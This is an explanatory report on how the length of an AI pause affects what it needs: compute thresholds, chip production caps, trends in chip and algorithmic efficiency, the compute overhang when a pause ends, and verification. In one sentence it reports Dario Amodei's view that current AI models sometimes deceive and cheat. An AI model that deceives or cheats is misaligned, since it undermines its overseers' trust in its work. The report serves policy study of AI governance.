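# How the length of an AI pause changes the measures it needs

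## What an AI pause restricts, and how long it is meant to last

An AI pause is an agreed or imposed stop to training AI systems more capable than those that already exist. Existing systems usually stay in use. The best-known proposal, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called for laboratories to stop for at least six months. Others have since proposed pauses and slowdowns lasting from a year to several decades. Nearly all these proposals reflect a worry that AI is gaining abilities faster than people are learning to understand and control it, and a hope that extra time would let people catch up.

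How long an AI pause should last is partly a practical matter. A rule that works well for six months may be useless in its eighth year, because chips, methods and governments will have changed.

The 2023 signatories asked for a stop to training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. Nine days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) referred instead to models *larger* than GPT-4, and added that the institute was not seeking a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market. The difference matters because a pause aims to limit what the frontier, meaning the most capable AI in existence at a given time, can do. Nobody can reliably predict what a system will be able to do before it is trained, but a company can calculate the size of a training run before it starts. Most proposals therefore limit size as a stand-in for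 ability.

### Training runs and their size

A language model is essentially a list of numbers, called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. In a training run, which takes weeks or months, computers feed the model enormous amounts of text, compare its predictions of what comes next with the actual text, and adjust the weights to improve the predictions. A pause normally does not restrict inference, which means running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question.

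A training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations in it. One operation, such as a single multiplication, is one FLOP. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so a model with 100 billion weights and ten trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, and describes both as near that year's frontier. Such figures are mostly outsiders' estimates, since companies publish little about their training.

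The other unit, the H100-equivalent, measures computing hardware. AI chips differ a lot in speed, so analysts convert them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, each of which performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses the unit to compare the computing capacity of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. The word "compute" can mean either the arithmetic or the chips that do it.

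Dividing a training run's total FLOP by the chips' FLOP per second gives the time it takes. Chips seldom reach their rated speed, and Scher and colleagues assume half of it when they estimate the cost of training runs. At half speed, 2,000 H100s perform 10^18 FLOP per second and would finish a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in about 46 days. Sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need almost sixteen years.

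A compute threshold is a limit, expressed in one of these units, above which a training run or a cluster of chips is illegal or subject to monitoring. Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites. By the same arithmetic, the largest legal unmonitored cluster would take about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is eight times the length of a six-month pause. A ten-year pause would give it enough time to reach that threshold, even if neither chips nor methods improved.

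### Why most proposals regulate chips

AI improves through more compute and better algorithms. Compute is much easier to police because inspectors can count chips, locate them and switch them off. A researcher can memorise an algorithm or copy it onto a memory stick, and inspectors have no way to track how many copies exist.

Scher and colleagues base their case for verification on the chips that frontier AI needs, which are expensive, specialised and required in the thousands. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) names Nvidia and Huawei among the few firms able to design AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the few able to make them. Most of the chips go into data centres that are hard to hide because they are so large and use so much electricity. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers,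 also identifies compute as one of the most promising places to check what developers are doing. It describes two broad approaches: controlling where the hardware goes and redesigning it to help with monitoring.

If a pause restricts training but permits inference, its enforcers need to know what each chip is doing as well as where it is, because the same chip can run an existing model for customers in the morning and train a new one in the afternoon. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to tell the two uses apart.

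A limit on chips does not stop people from finding better methods, which would let the permitted amount of compute produce a more capable system. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some AI research, a step they describe as controversial and normally a bad idea. They think this could be enforced because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. That judgement depends on how people behave, and it is much less certain than a count of chips.

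### How long, and for what

The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would last at least six months. During that time, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would then enforce.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thought little of the idea of a pause in 2023. Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, so nobody had a good plan for using the time. He now thinks it could be used well, because current models act on their own and sometimes deceive and cheat, which makes them worth studying. In his view, spending "an extra year or two" on alignment (getting AI systems to want and do what their makers intend) before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going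 seriously wrong. The matter is urgent partly because AI plays a growing role in building the next generation of AI, which he says has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026.

The five-year figure comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit best known for its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* recommends "Plan A", in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, the two countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities in the early 2030s, then hold it mid-decade at about the level of the most gifted humans. Very large numbers of AIs at that level, confined to guarded data centres, then work on alignment until people can trust them with more.

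Accounts of Plan A disagree about the length of the pause. Astral Codex Ten describes roughly ten years of work by the genius-level systems, while Semafor describes a pause of a couple of years. Some of the confusion probably arises because the plan includes more than one pause. *A short summary of AI 2040* also describes an early halt to all new training runs while the governments negotiate. The later, longer pause lasts about five years, from about 2035 to about 2040.

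Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want one of the longest pauses, a halt for as long as safety requires, "potentially decades". They considered five years, which they write might cut the risk substantially but might also be too short, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They therefore recommend preparing for a long halt, which leaders could later shorten. The conditions they suggest for ending it include a record, over years, of solving alignment problems, and agreement among experts that the methods work. The Statement on Superintelligence (2025), which the Future of Life Institute hosts, sets similar conditions: a broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

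The shorter proposals set a fixed length for the pause, while the MIRI proposal would keep it in place until there is a scientific consensus. Officials running a six-month pause can plan around its end date. Without an end date, they would have to build inspections that can last for decades or expect to rebuild them during the pause.

A long pause is also not necessarily a useful one. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that five years spent studying the right kind of AI, with plenty of help from capable models, could reduce the danger far more than ten years spent at a low level of capability. It puts the chance of a great future at 95% after a ten-year slowdown like Plan A's, 50% after ten years of crude limits on compute, and 20% with no slowdown. These are the guesses of one person, who helped write Plan A, but the gap between the two ten-year estimates is a reason not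 to rank proposals by length alone.

How long a pause can last also depends on who takes part. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, but without worldwide enforcement, they estimated that the next competitor would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. If those estimates are roughly right, one country can manage the shortest pause on the list by itself, but the longer ones need almost every country to take part.

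### Stopping and slowing down

Many recent appeals that sound like calls for a pause are requests for something milder. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and stresses that the request is limited, since the signatories want to be able to slow down later and are not asking anyone to change speed now.

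Amodei wants AI development to start slowing, but says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, which Anthropic has committed to on its own. Next come common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The "extra year or two" is therefore time that companies would gain by slowing down rather than stopping.

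Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. By that definition, a full stop is the slowest pace. Their proposals for American companies show how similar a full pause and a slower pace can be in practice. For a temporary full pause, the government could require companies to use all their compute for inference. For a slower pace, it could require them to use at least 70% for inference for outside customers and at least 25% for safety work that they publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else.

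A full stop is easier to check, because any large training run is a breach. Under the second scheme, somebody has to decide whether a given project is really about safety. Lifland and colleagues try to avoid disputes over this by requiring companies to publish all the code and results from the safety share, with few exceptions. They reason that no company will do its most valuable work where competitors can see it. They see the full stop mainly as a stopgap until rules that allow training to resume are ready.

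Over longer periods, the choice depends largely on how stable a deal would be. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the reasoning behind Plan A, which is that a complete stop makes sense if the deal is likely to hold and if more capable AIs would be little help with safety or too dangerous to use. Plan A favors careful progress while the deal lasts, in the expectation that even a well-run complete stop could plausibly collapse within a decade or so.

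### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Government talks on AI have mostly concerned matters other than a pause. In September, the United States and China held their first AI dialogue, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the two countries agreed the same month to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. In November, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump spoke of a need for joint guardrails. The American side also said that both leaders want humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government has explained how this would work.

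Britain wants a wider agreement when it chairs the G20 in 2027. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks as the contents of the proposed "Manchester Compact". None of these limits training. As of early December, no binding international pause is in force.

### What time does to a pause

If governments agreed to a pause, four processes would start to weaken it. Factories would keep making more and better chips, so a forbidden training run would take fewer machines and less money each year. Researchers would find better methods, so the same capability would take fewer FLOP and a fixed FLOP threshold would allow more capable systems. Inspectors would miss some chips, and whoever held them could keep using them for as long as the pause lasted. Enforcement would decline as leaders changed, other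 disputes arose and the original alarm faded.

The four processes run at different speeds. A hidden cluster runs from the first day but may need years to achieve anything, while a single election could end a government's support. Astral Codex Ten treats the risks that grow with time as a reason to finish the job within a decade or two. Scher and colleagues would continue the pause for as long as necessary, but concede that this may not be practical. Much of this disagreement is about how fast the processes run, and researchers have measured some of these rates and can at least estimate others. The question for a pause of a given length is which of the four processes has time to matter.

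## Chip production and chip improvement during a pause

Chip factories can keep running under a ban on training large models. More chips and better chips weaken a pause in different ways, and researchers have measured how fast chip numbers and chip performance are growing.

### How fast chips improve and multiply

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Epoch AI divided the total rated speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. The true rate is probably between 36% and 66%. Most of the gains come with new generations of chips, so they arrive in jumps. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then by roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. During a six-month pause, it might therefore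 barely improve, or it might rise by about 40%.

Performance per watt matters because electricity limits the size of a data centre and helps inspectors find it. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) estimates the rate of improvement, but newer sales data suggest the pace is uneven. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B300, which reached buyers in 2025, does about 2.5 times the work of an H100 and uses twice the power, a gain of only 26% per watt in roughly three years. By contrast, Google's TPU v7 does almost six times as much per watt as the TPU v4 chips that Google was buying in late 2022. Forty percent a year is a reasonable middle estimate, but it is unreliable for projections over ten years.

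The total stock of chips grows much faster than either. By the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates, makers had sold chips worth about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which about 16 million were already running. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. When sales grow at a steady rate, the stock soon grows at the same rate, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* does report a 2.6-fold rise in computing capacity over a year. (An estimate of 3.3-fold growth from early 2026 is still in circulation, but it includes the surge of 2023.)

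If these rates held, chips would change this much during pauses of different lengths:

| | Growth per year | After six months | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.2× | 7.3× | 54× |
| Performance per watt | 1.40× | 1.2× | 5.4× | 29× |
| Installed stock of chips | 2.5× | 1.6× | 98× | 9,500× |

The last number in the table is not a forecast, because money and electricity would run out first. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year while each dollar buys 49% more, spending has to rise by about 68% a year. Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, so after ten years they would be spending around $42 trillion a year, more than the American economy now produces. AI computing currently draws tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares to the draw of New York State. A 9,500-fold larger stock would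 need about 330 times as much, even with chips 29 times as efficient. The financial strain is already visible in company accounts. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that five large technology companies' capital spending would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

So growth in the stock of chips is the more important trend at first, because companies can order more of the same chip faster than engineers can design a better one. Limits on money and electricity will slow that growth, probably well before ten years are up. Those limits don't apply to improvements in chip design, which matter most to somebody who wants only a small cluster. In 2025, the 2,000 H100s that could finish a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in 46 days cost roughly $60 million. At the measured rate of improvement, equivalent hardware would cost about $8.5 million after five years and a little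 over $1 million after ten. Over those ten years, its power use would fall from 1.4 megawatts to about 50 kilowatts at Rahman's rate, or to about 640 kilowatts at Nvidia's slower recent rate. Limiting the world's total stock of chips would not prevent these reductions in cost and power use if factories kept making better chips.

### Letting production continue, capping it or stopping it

A cap could hold factories to their present output. Even then, a year's output would equal about nine-tenths of all the AI computing power in existence, given recent growth rates. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that the speed of an individual chip rises by 36% a year, so a cap on the number of chips would let the computing power produced each year keep growing. A cap in H100-equivalents would prevent this because it limits computing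 power directly.

| Policy | Stock after six months | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production keeps growing | 1.6× | 98× | 9,500× |
| Cap on the number of chips | 1.5× | 12× | 63× |
| Cap in H100-equivalents | 1.5× | 5.6× | 10× |
| No production | 1× | 1× or less | 1× or less |

These figures don't account for chips wearing out. Epoch AI thinks a data-centre chip typically lasts three to six years. With that lifespan, a cap in H100-equivalents would hold the stock at 3 to 5.5 times its present size, because old chips would eventually fail as fast as new ones arrived.

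Capping chip production achieves almost nothing over six months. Even a complete stop would take a while to have a visible effect, because about 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. If the factories had closed then, the stock of running chips would still have grown by a quarter as buyers installed what they had bought. Over five years the choice of policy makes a very large difference, and the gap between letting production grow and capping it is much larger than the gap between capping it and stopping it.

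The advantage of stopping production is that performance per dollar would stop improving for buyers even if engineers kept designing better chips, because no factory could make them. The main drawback is for users of existing models, which a pause normally leaves in service. They would have to share a stock of chips that shrinks as the chips fail. Old chips would also stay important for longer. Epoch AI found that, at the growth rates of past years, a generation of Nvidia chips fell below half of total computing power about four years after its introduction. With no new chips, today's would remain the best that anyone had, including any that inspectors had failed to find.

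Plan A is the main source of the argument for letting production continue. It proposes that AI keep advancing slowly during the deal, and it favors getting that progress from compute rather than algorithms because chips are easier to guard. Plentiful chips would also let developers use safer methods that need more computing for the same result. However, continued production would make inspection harder. To be sure that nobody has hidden 20,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors must account for 99.9% of a stock of 20 million. Five years of unrestricted growth would bring the stock to two billion, and they would then have to account for 99.999% of it.

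### Enforcing a limit at the factories

A production limit is enforceable because so few companies can make the parts. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make almost all advanced processors and also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Just three companies make this high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

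*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that chip production is concentrated enough today for governments to control the supply of new AI chips. Under its proposed system, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. Governments would by default block chips and chipmaking machines from going anywhere else, and would halt any factory that inspectors could not track. If these measures failed, governments could stop production entirely, because there are only a handful of plants to close. Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that the paper compares, six would track production but only two would cap it.

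Memory and packaging look like the best places to apply a cap. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that these two, rather than the processors, had limited the output of AI chips in 2025, so a cap there would reduce output immediately. Inspectors could also check one stage against another to find memory that never ended up in a finished chip and must have gone elsewhere.

Counting chips accurately would require access to the factories' own records. Epoch AI estimates the supply of parts from outside, using TSMC's revenue, reported packaging capacity and what the memory makers disclose. Such methods give a good idea of the overall scale, but with a wide margin of error. Epoch AI's estimate of B300 sales in the third quarter of 2025 ranges from about 460,000 to 640,000 chips, which is wide enough for a cheat to hide tens of thousands of them.

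Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether such controls are technically possible, and set aside the legal, commercial and diplomatic obstacles. These obstacles are considerable because the key firms are spread over several countries and China has its own chipmakers. Huawei sold an estimated 130,000 H100-equivalents of its Ascend chips in the third quarter of 2025. That is only about a tenth of Nvidia's sales of B300s alone, but a cap that excluded China would leave Huawei free to increase production.

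### Covert factories and consumer chips

A country that wanted to evade a cap might build a chip factory in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could do this today for frontier AI chips, because the plant would be too large and complicated. They expect that to remain true "in the coming years", but don't say how many. They expect secret factories to become practical as a forbidden training run needs less computing power, because a smaller, cruder plant would then be enough. Even so, they think a factory would be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

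A secret chip plant would find it harder to get the machines, materials and experienced engineers it needs than to make enough chips. Nvidia's older A100 does about a third of the work of an H100, so about 6,300 of them would match the 2,000 H100s in the earlier example. Nvidia sold more than 200,000 A100s in a single quarter of 2022, and a secret plant would need to make only a small fraction of that number. How long it would take to gather the machines, materials and engineers is a matter of judgement. Planners of a six-month pause can safely ignore secret factories, and planners of a five-year pause probably can too if governments track chipmaking machines from the start. For a pause of ten years or more, planners have no good reason to assume that nobody will manage to build one.

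Ordinary consumer chips may become a problem sooner. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis, as do most plans for monitoring AI chips. Gaming cards need neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, so a cap at those stages would not cover them. How soon they matter depends on how far they lag behind. The fastest current cards do roughly a fifth of the work of an H100. If cards improve by 36% a year, the successors to these would match the H100 in a little over five years. Successors to a card that does a tenth of the H100's work would need about seven and a half.

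Matching the raw speed of 2,000 H100s would take about 10,000 of the fastest gaming cards now, about 2,200 after five years and fewer than 500 after ten. Comparing raw speed alone makes the danger look closer than it is, because training a large model also depends on memory and fast links between chips, and gaming cards are weak at both. But ordinary people buy millions of these cards, and no one keeps a register of them. An agreement meant to last more than about five years would have to limit the cards' speed, memory or ability to work together before the powerful versions were sold to the public.

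### The overhang when a pause ends

When a pause ends, even if it worked as intended, developers can immediately use all the chips that factories made during it. Critics of pauses argue that this compute overhang cancels much of the benefit, because progress that would have come in steps, with time to study each new system, comes in a rush.

The size of the rush depends on chip policy. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. After five years of unrestricted production, a developer with the same share of the world's chips could train a model with 98 times as much compute, a jump equal to nearly three years of normal growth. With a cap in H100-equivalents, the jump would equal about one year's growth. After a six-month pause, the jump would equal three to four months' growth, with or without a cap.

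Some progress is therefore only postponed and then compressed, but a pause still gains time. In the worst of these cases, the world goes five years without larger models and then makes up three years of progress, for a net delay of two years. The stronger worry is that people may cope less well with three years of change in a few months than with the same change over three years.

The history of other technologies is of little help in judging how likely such a rush is. A researcher who searched it for overhangs found that they were uncommon. The closest case was land speed records, which partly caught up after a gap, but the catch-up did not last, and few people had ever put much effort into breaking the records.

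Readers of that study suggested a better candidate. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleship construction until the mid-1930s, and American naval tonnage then appeared to rise almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. The researcher checked figures for the great powers' navies from 1865 to 2011 and found what looked like an overhang in the American fleet, perhaps another in the Italian fleet, and none elsewhere. A specialist in naval history then pointed out that the data mixed warships with supply vessels and active ships with reserves, and that some entries seemed wrong by a factor of ten. The researcher stopped trusting the data and could not find a better set. Even good data might not have settled the question, because the United States was at war and would have built many ships regardless of the treaty.

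Aircraft kept improving while the naval treaty limited battleships, so the navies that rearmed in the late 1930s could build much more effective aircraft carriers. Similarly, chips could keep improving during an AI pause that stops training but not chip production. In most technologies, a halt to the work also halts investment in the tools, which may be why overhangs are rare. Their rarity is therefore reassuring mainly for a pause that also covers chip production.

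### An early pause can lower risk despite the overhang

Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, tests the worry with a mathematical model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The model follows an AI company from the point where AI can do all its software engineering to the point where AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Gan assumes that this takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, both judgements taken from the AI Futures Project. In the model, compute doubles every six months whatever the company does, and quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research.

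The model has two kinds of hazard. State hazard comes from having a powerful system around and builds up each month people use it. Step hazard comes from creating a stronger system and depends on how far capability rises. If *H* is the sum of both over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), so a 75% chance corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39.

Suppose safety research achieves nothing. A company that pauses for 12 months at the beginning adds only 0.028 to *H* while it waits, because its current system is still fairly safe. When it resumes, it has four times the compute and at first moves twice as fast as it otherwise would have. In the model, it finishes after about 23 months of development instead of 30. The overhang is therefore large, since the company makes up nearly seven of the twelve lost months. But moving faster also means it spends less time with each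 dangerous system, which lowers *H* by 0.201. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%.

A later pause does worse because the company waits alongside a more dangerous system, while the reduction in risk afterwards stays about the same. The two effects balance for a pause that starts at month 12.8, and any later start raises the risk. This result holds even if 75% is far too high, because a lower level of danger would shrink both the risk added during the pause and the reduction afterwards in proportion, so they would still balance in the same month.

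The weak point, which Gan acknowledges, is the assumption that a given step in capability is equally dangerous whether the company takes it quickly or slowly. People who worry about an overhang believe that faster steps are more dangerous. In this version of the model, step hazard is about 0.69, half of the total, and the early pause lowers *H* by a net 0.173. The benefit would therefore disappear if haste made the steps more than about 25% more dangerous, which seems plausible for a company moving between a third faster and twice as fast as before. Gan's result shows that an overhang need not make a pause harmful, but it depends too heavily on this assumption to show that an overhang is harmless.

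The companion paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies the same assumption, that compute keeps growing, to agreements between countries, where it also affects how long a country has to respond to a breach.

### Ways to shrink the overhang

A production cap is the simplest remedy because it leaves fewer chips available to speed up AI development. The other remedies are attempts to control what happens to chips once they are made.

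One option is a gradual restart. Under a policy Gan calls a replay, a company resuming after a pause may use only as much compute for capability research as it would have used at the same stage without the pause. If it used half its compute for this research before a year's pause, and its compute quadrupled during the pause, it may use only an eighth when it resumes. Progress then continues at its original pace, with every advance exactly a year late, and the spare compute can go to customers or safety research. In a version of the model where safety research works, a year's pause at the start followed by a replay leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe. The chance is 20% for a similar pause that begins six weeks later and ends with a return to full-scale research.

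Checking how companies use their compute gets harder as the pause gets longer. After five years of unrestricted chip production, a replay would allow a company to use about 0.5% of its compute for capability research, and inspectors would have to verify that the other 99.5% was used for something else. With a cap in H100-equivalents, the share would be about 9%, which leaves more room for error. Safety research and capability research are difficult to tell apart, as Gan notes, so even a well-staffed inspectorate might misjudge a few percent.

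A gradual restart also requires somebody to be in charge when the pause ends. If the agreement collapses in a quarrel, each country will use every chip it has. To guard against this, Plan A proposes that the United States build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and that China build its own in Canada, next to the United States. Neither could defend its chips there against the other. If the deal failed, each would destroy its data centres there as it left so that the other couldn't seize them. Both would then fall back on smaller reserves, agreed in advance and sized to preserve the original balance.

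The data centres are placed near the rival's territory, which is meant to prevent a war over the chips by making it the owner's best move to destroy them itself. If the data centres were far from the rival, the owner might hope to keep them, the rival might fight to take them, or both might decide that destroying them was not worth the trouble and race ahead with the chips intact.

Leaders might not give the order. They would be destroying the most valuable equipment their country owned during a crisis, trusting a promise that the other side was doing the same. The plan also needs two host countries willing to have such targets on their soil.

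It would also take effect slowly. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States. If the deal broke down in its first two years, most of the chips would still be there. By the fifth year of unrestricted production, the chips that existed at the start would make up about 1% of the total, and nearly all chips could be at the exposed sites.

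## Algorithmic progress and the falling compute needed for a given capability

Even if factories stopped making AI chips, the existing ones would become more useful, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models on the same hardware. They call this algorithmic progress, although part of it comes from better training data. Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that data may account for most of it.

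The speed of algorithmic progress is much harder to estimate than the speed of chip improvement. In early 2026, Ho reviewed the published estimates and found that their margins of error spanned 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

### Measuring the improvement

Researchers estimate the rate of algorithmic progress from the training compute, performance and release dates of many models. Newer models usually have more compute as well as better methods, so the hard part is separating their effects. If one year's models match the previous year's scores with a third of the compute, algorithmic progress is threefold a year.

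The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted a formula to 231 models, scoring each by how accurately it predicts text. According to Epoch AI's summary, the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of just under three each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The formula assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods on any given date, which Ho now calls clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this error could have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was.

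Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried a different method. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, *C*, and related it to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the gain from giving the same recipe more compute, and *b* is the quality of the recipe. *k* was estimated from three families of Llama models, because models within each family differ in size but share a recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so a year of better recipes had the same effect as multiplying compute by *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The estimate of *k* is the weakest part of this calculation. Using one Llama family alone gives a rate of fourfold a year, using another gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

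The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which Aaron Scher wrote in December 2025. For each level of capability, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with record-low compute. The weighted average of the slopes is a 60-fold fall in compute per year, and the median is 16-fold. With so few models on each line, a single pair can produce an absurd slope. GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute, which implies a 240-million-fold fall per year. In replies to comments, Scher accepted that outliers distort the average, but pointed out that capability levels without those models still gave 16-fold to 26-fold.

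Scher's result is higher partly because it measures how little compute anyone needs to reach a level that somebody else has already reached. Copying reduces that compute, as do improvements in post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its initial training on text. During a pause, this is the more relevant rate for a small project trying to reach the existing frontier, but it is a much weaker guide to how fast anyone could move beyond it.

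Other evidence favors a slower rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, compares the 2024 figure with two that nearly match it, Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year and the threefold estimate in *The Price of Progress* (2025). The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because *The Price of Progress* starts from the falling price of using open models and subtracts the effect of cheaper hardware, so it measures the cost of running models rather than training them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic progress cut the cost of matching GPT-2's text prediction 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

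Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Ho warns that this guess might change from one day to the next. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3, 3.5 and 10 times a year, and use 3 in their calculations.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

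Most of these estimates assume that a better method is equally useful however much compute a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested that assumption by training small models with old and new methods. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a 2017 design that replaced an older one called the LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy level of text prediction, and 29 times less to reach a harder level. Extrapolating to about 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023, gives even an early Transformer an advantage of about 350-fold.

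The other improvements they tested together gave less than a tenfold gain. Even after including other researchers' figures for the methods they did not test, they found less than a 100-fold gain for small models between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year. For large models they found a gain of about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain for large models came from the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text.

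If this is right, much of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries came from using a few discoveries at ever larger sizes. A pause that stopped training runs from growing would then also stop much of the algorithmic progress, and anyone confined to small runs would gain at the slower rate.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the idea with an extreme case. In the usual formula, capability is *A* × *T*, where *A* is the efficiency of the methods and *T* is training compute, so better methods always help. In the extreme case, capability is *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*. Once *A* exceeds *T*, new discoveries add nothing until somebody trains a larger model. The discoveries would still accumulate, and developers could apply them all at once when the pause ended, adding to the compute overhang.

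There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this finding. The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights, and Ho points out that the conclusions depend on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for gains that grow with scale and found a negligible effect in its own data, although Cunningham and colleagues consider Gundlach's evidence conclusive. The 700-fold saving at GPT-2's level also fits the theory poorly, because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. Ho adds that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Dependence on scale is probably real, but it seems to explain less of the recent progress than of the progress before 2023.

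Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate depends heavily on the baseline, so fast progress relative to an obsolete method doesn't guarantee any progress relative to a current one. They consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that all use the same efficient design, a mixture of experts. These models appear to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers throughout.

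### How much compute a discovery takes

Researchers also need compute to find better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute the original experiments used for 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. About half of the innovations would have been possible under a limit of eight H100s, and about half under a separate limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2. A quarter needed almost no arithmetic, because they were ways of doing the same calculation more efficiently. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites, could repeat them in under an hour and a half.

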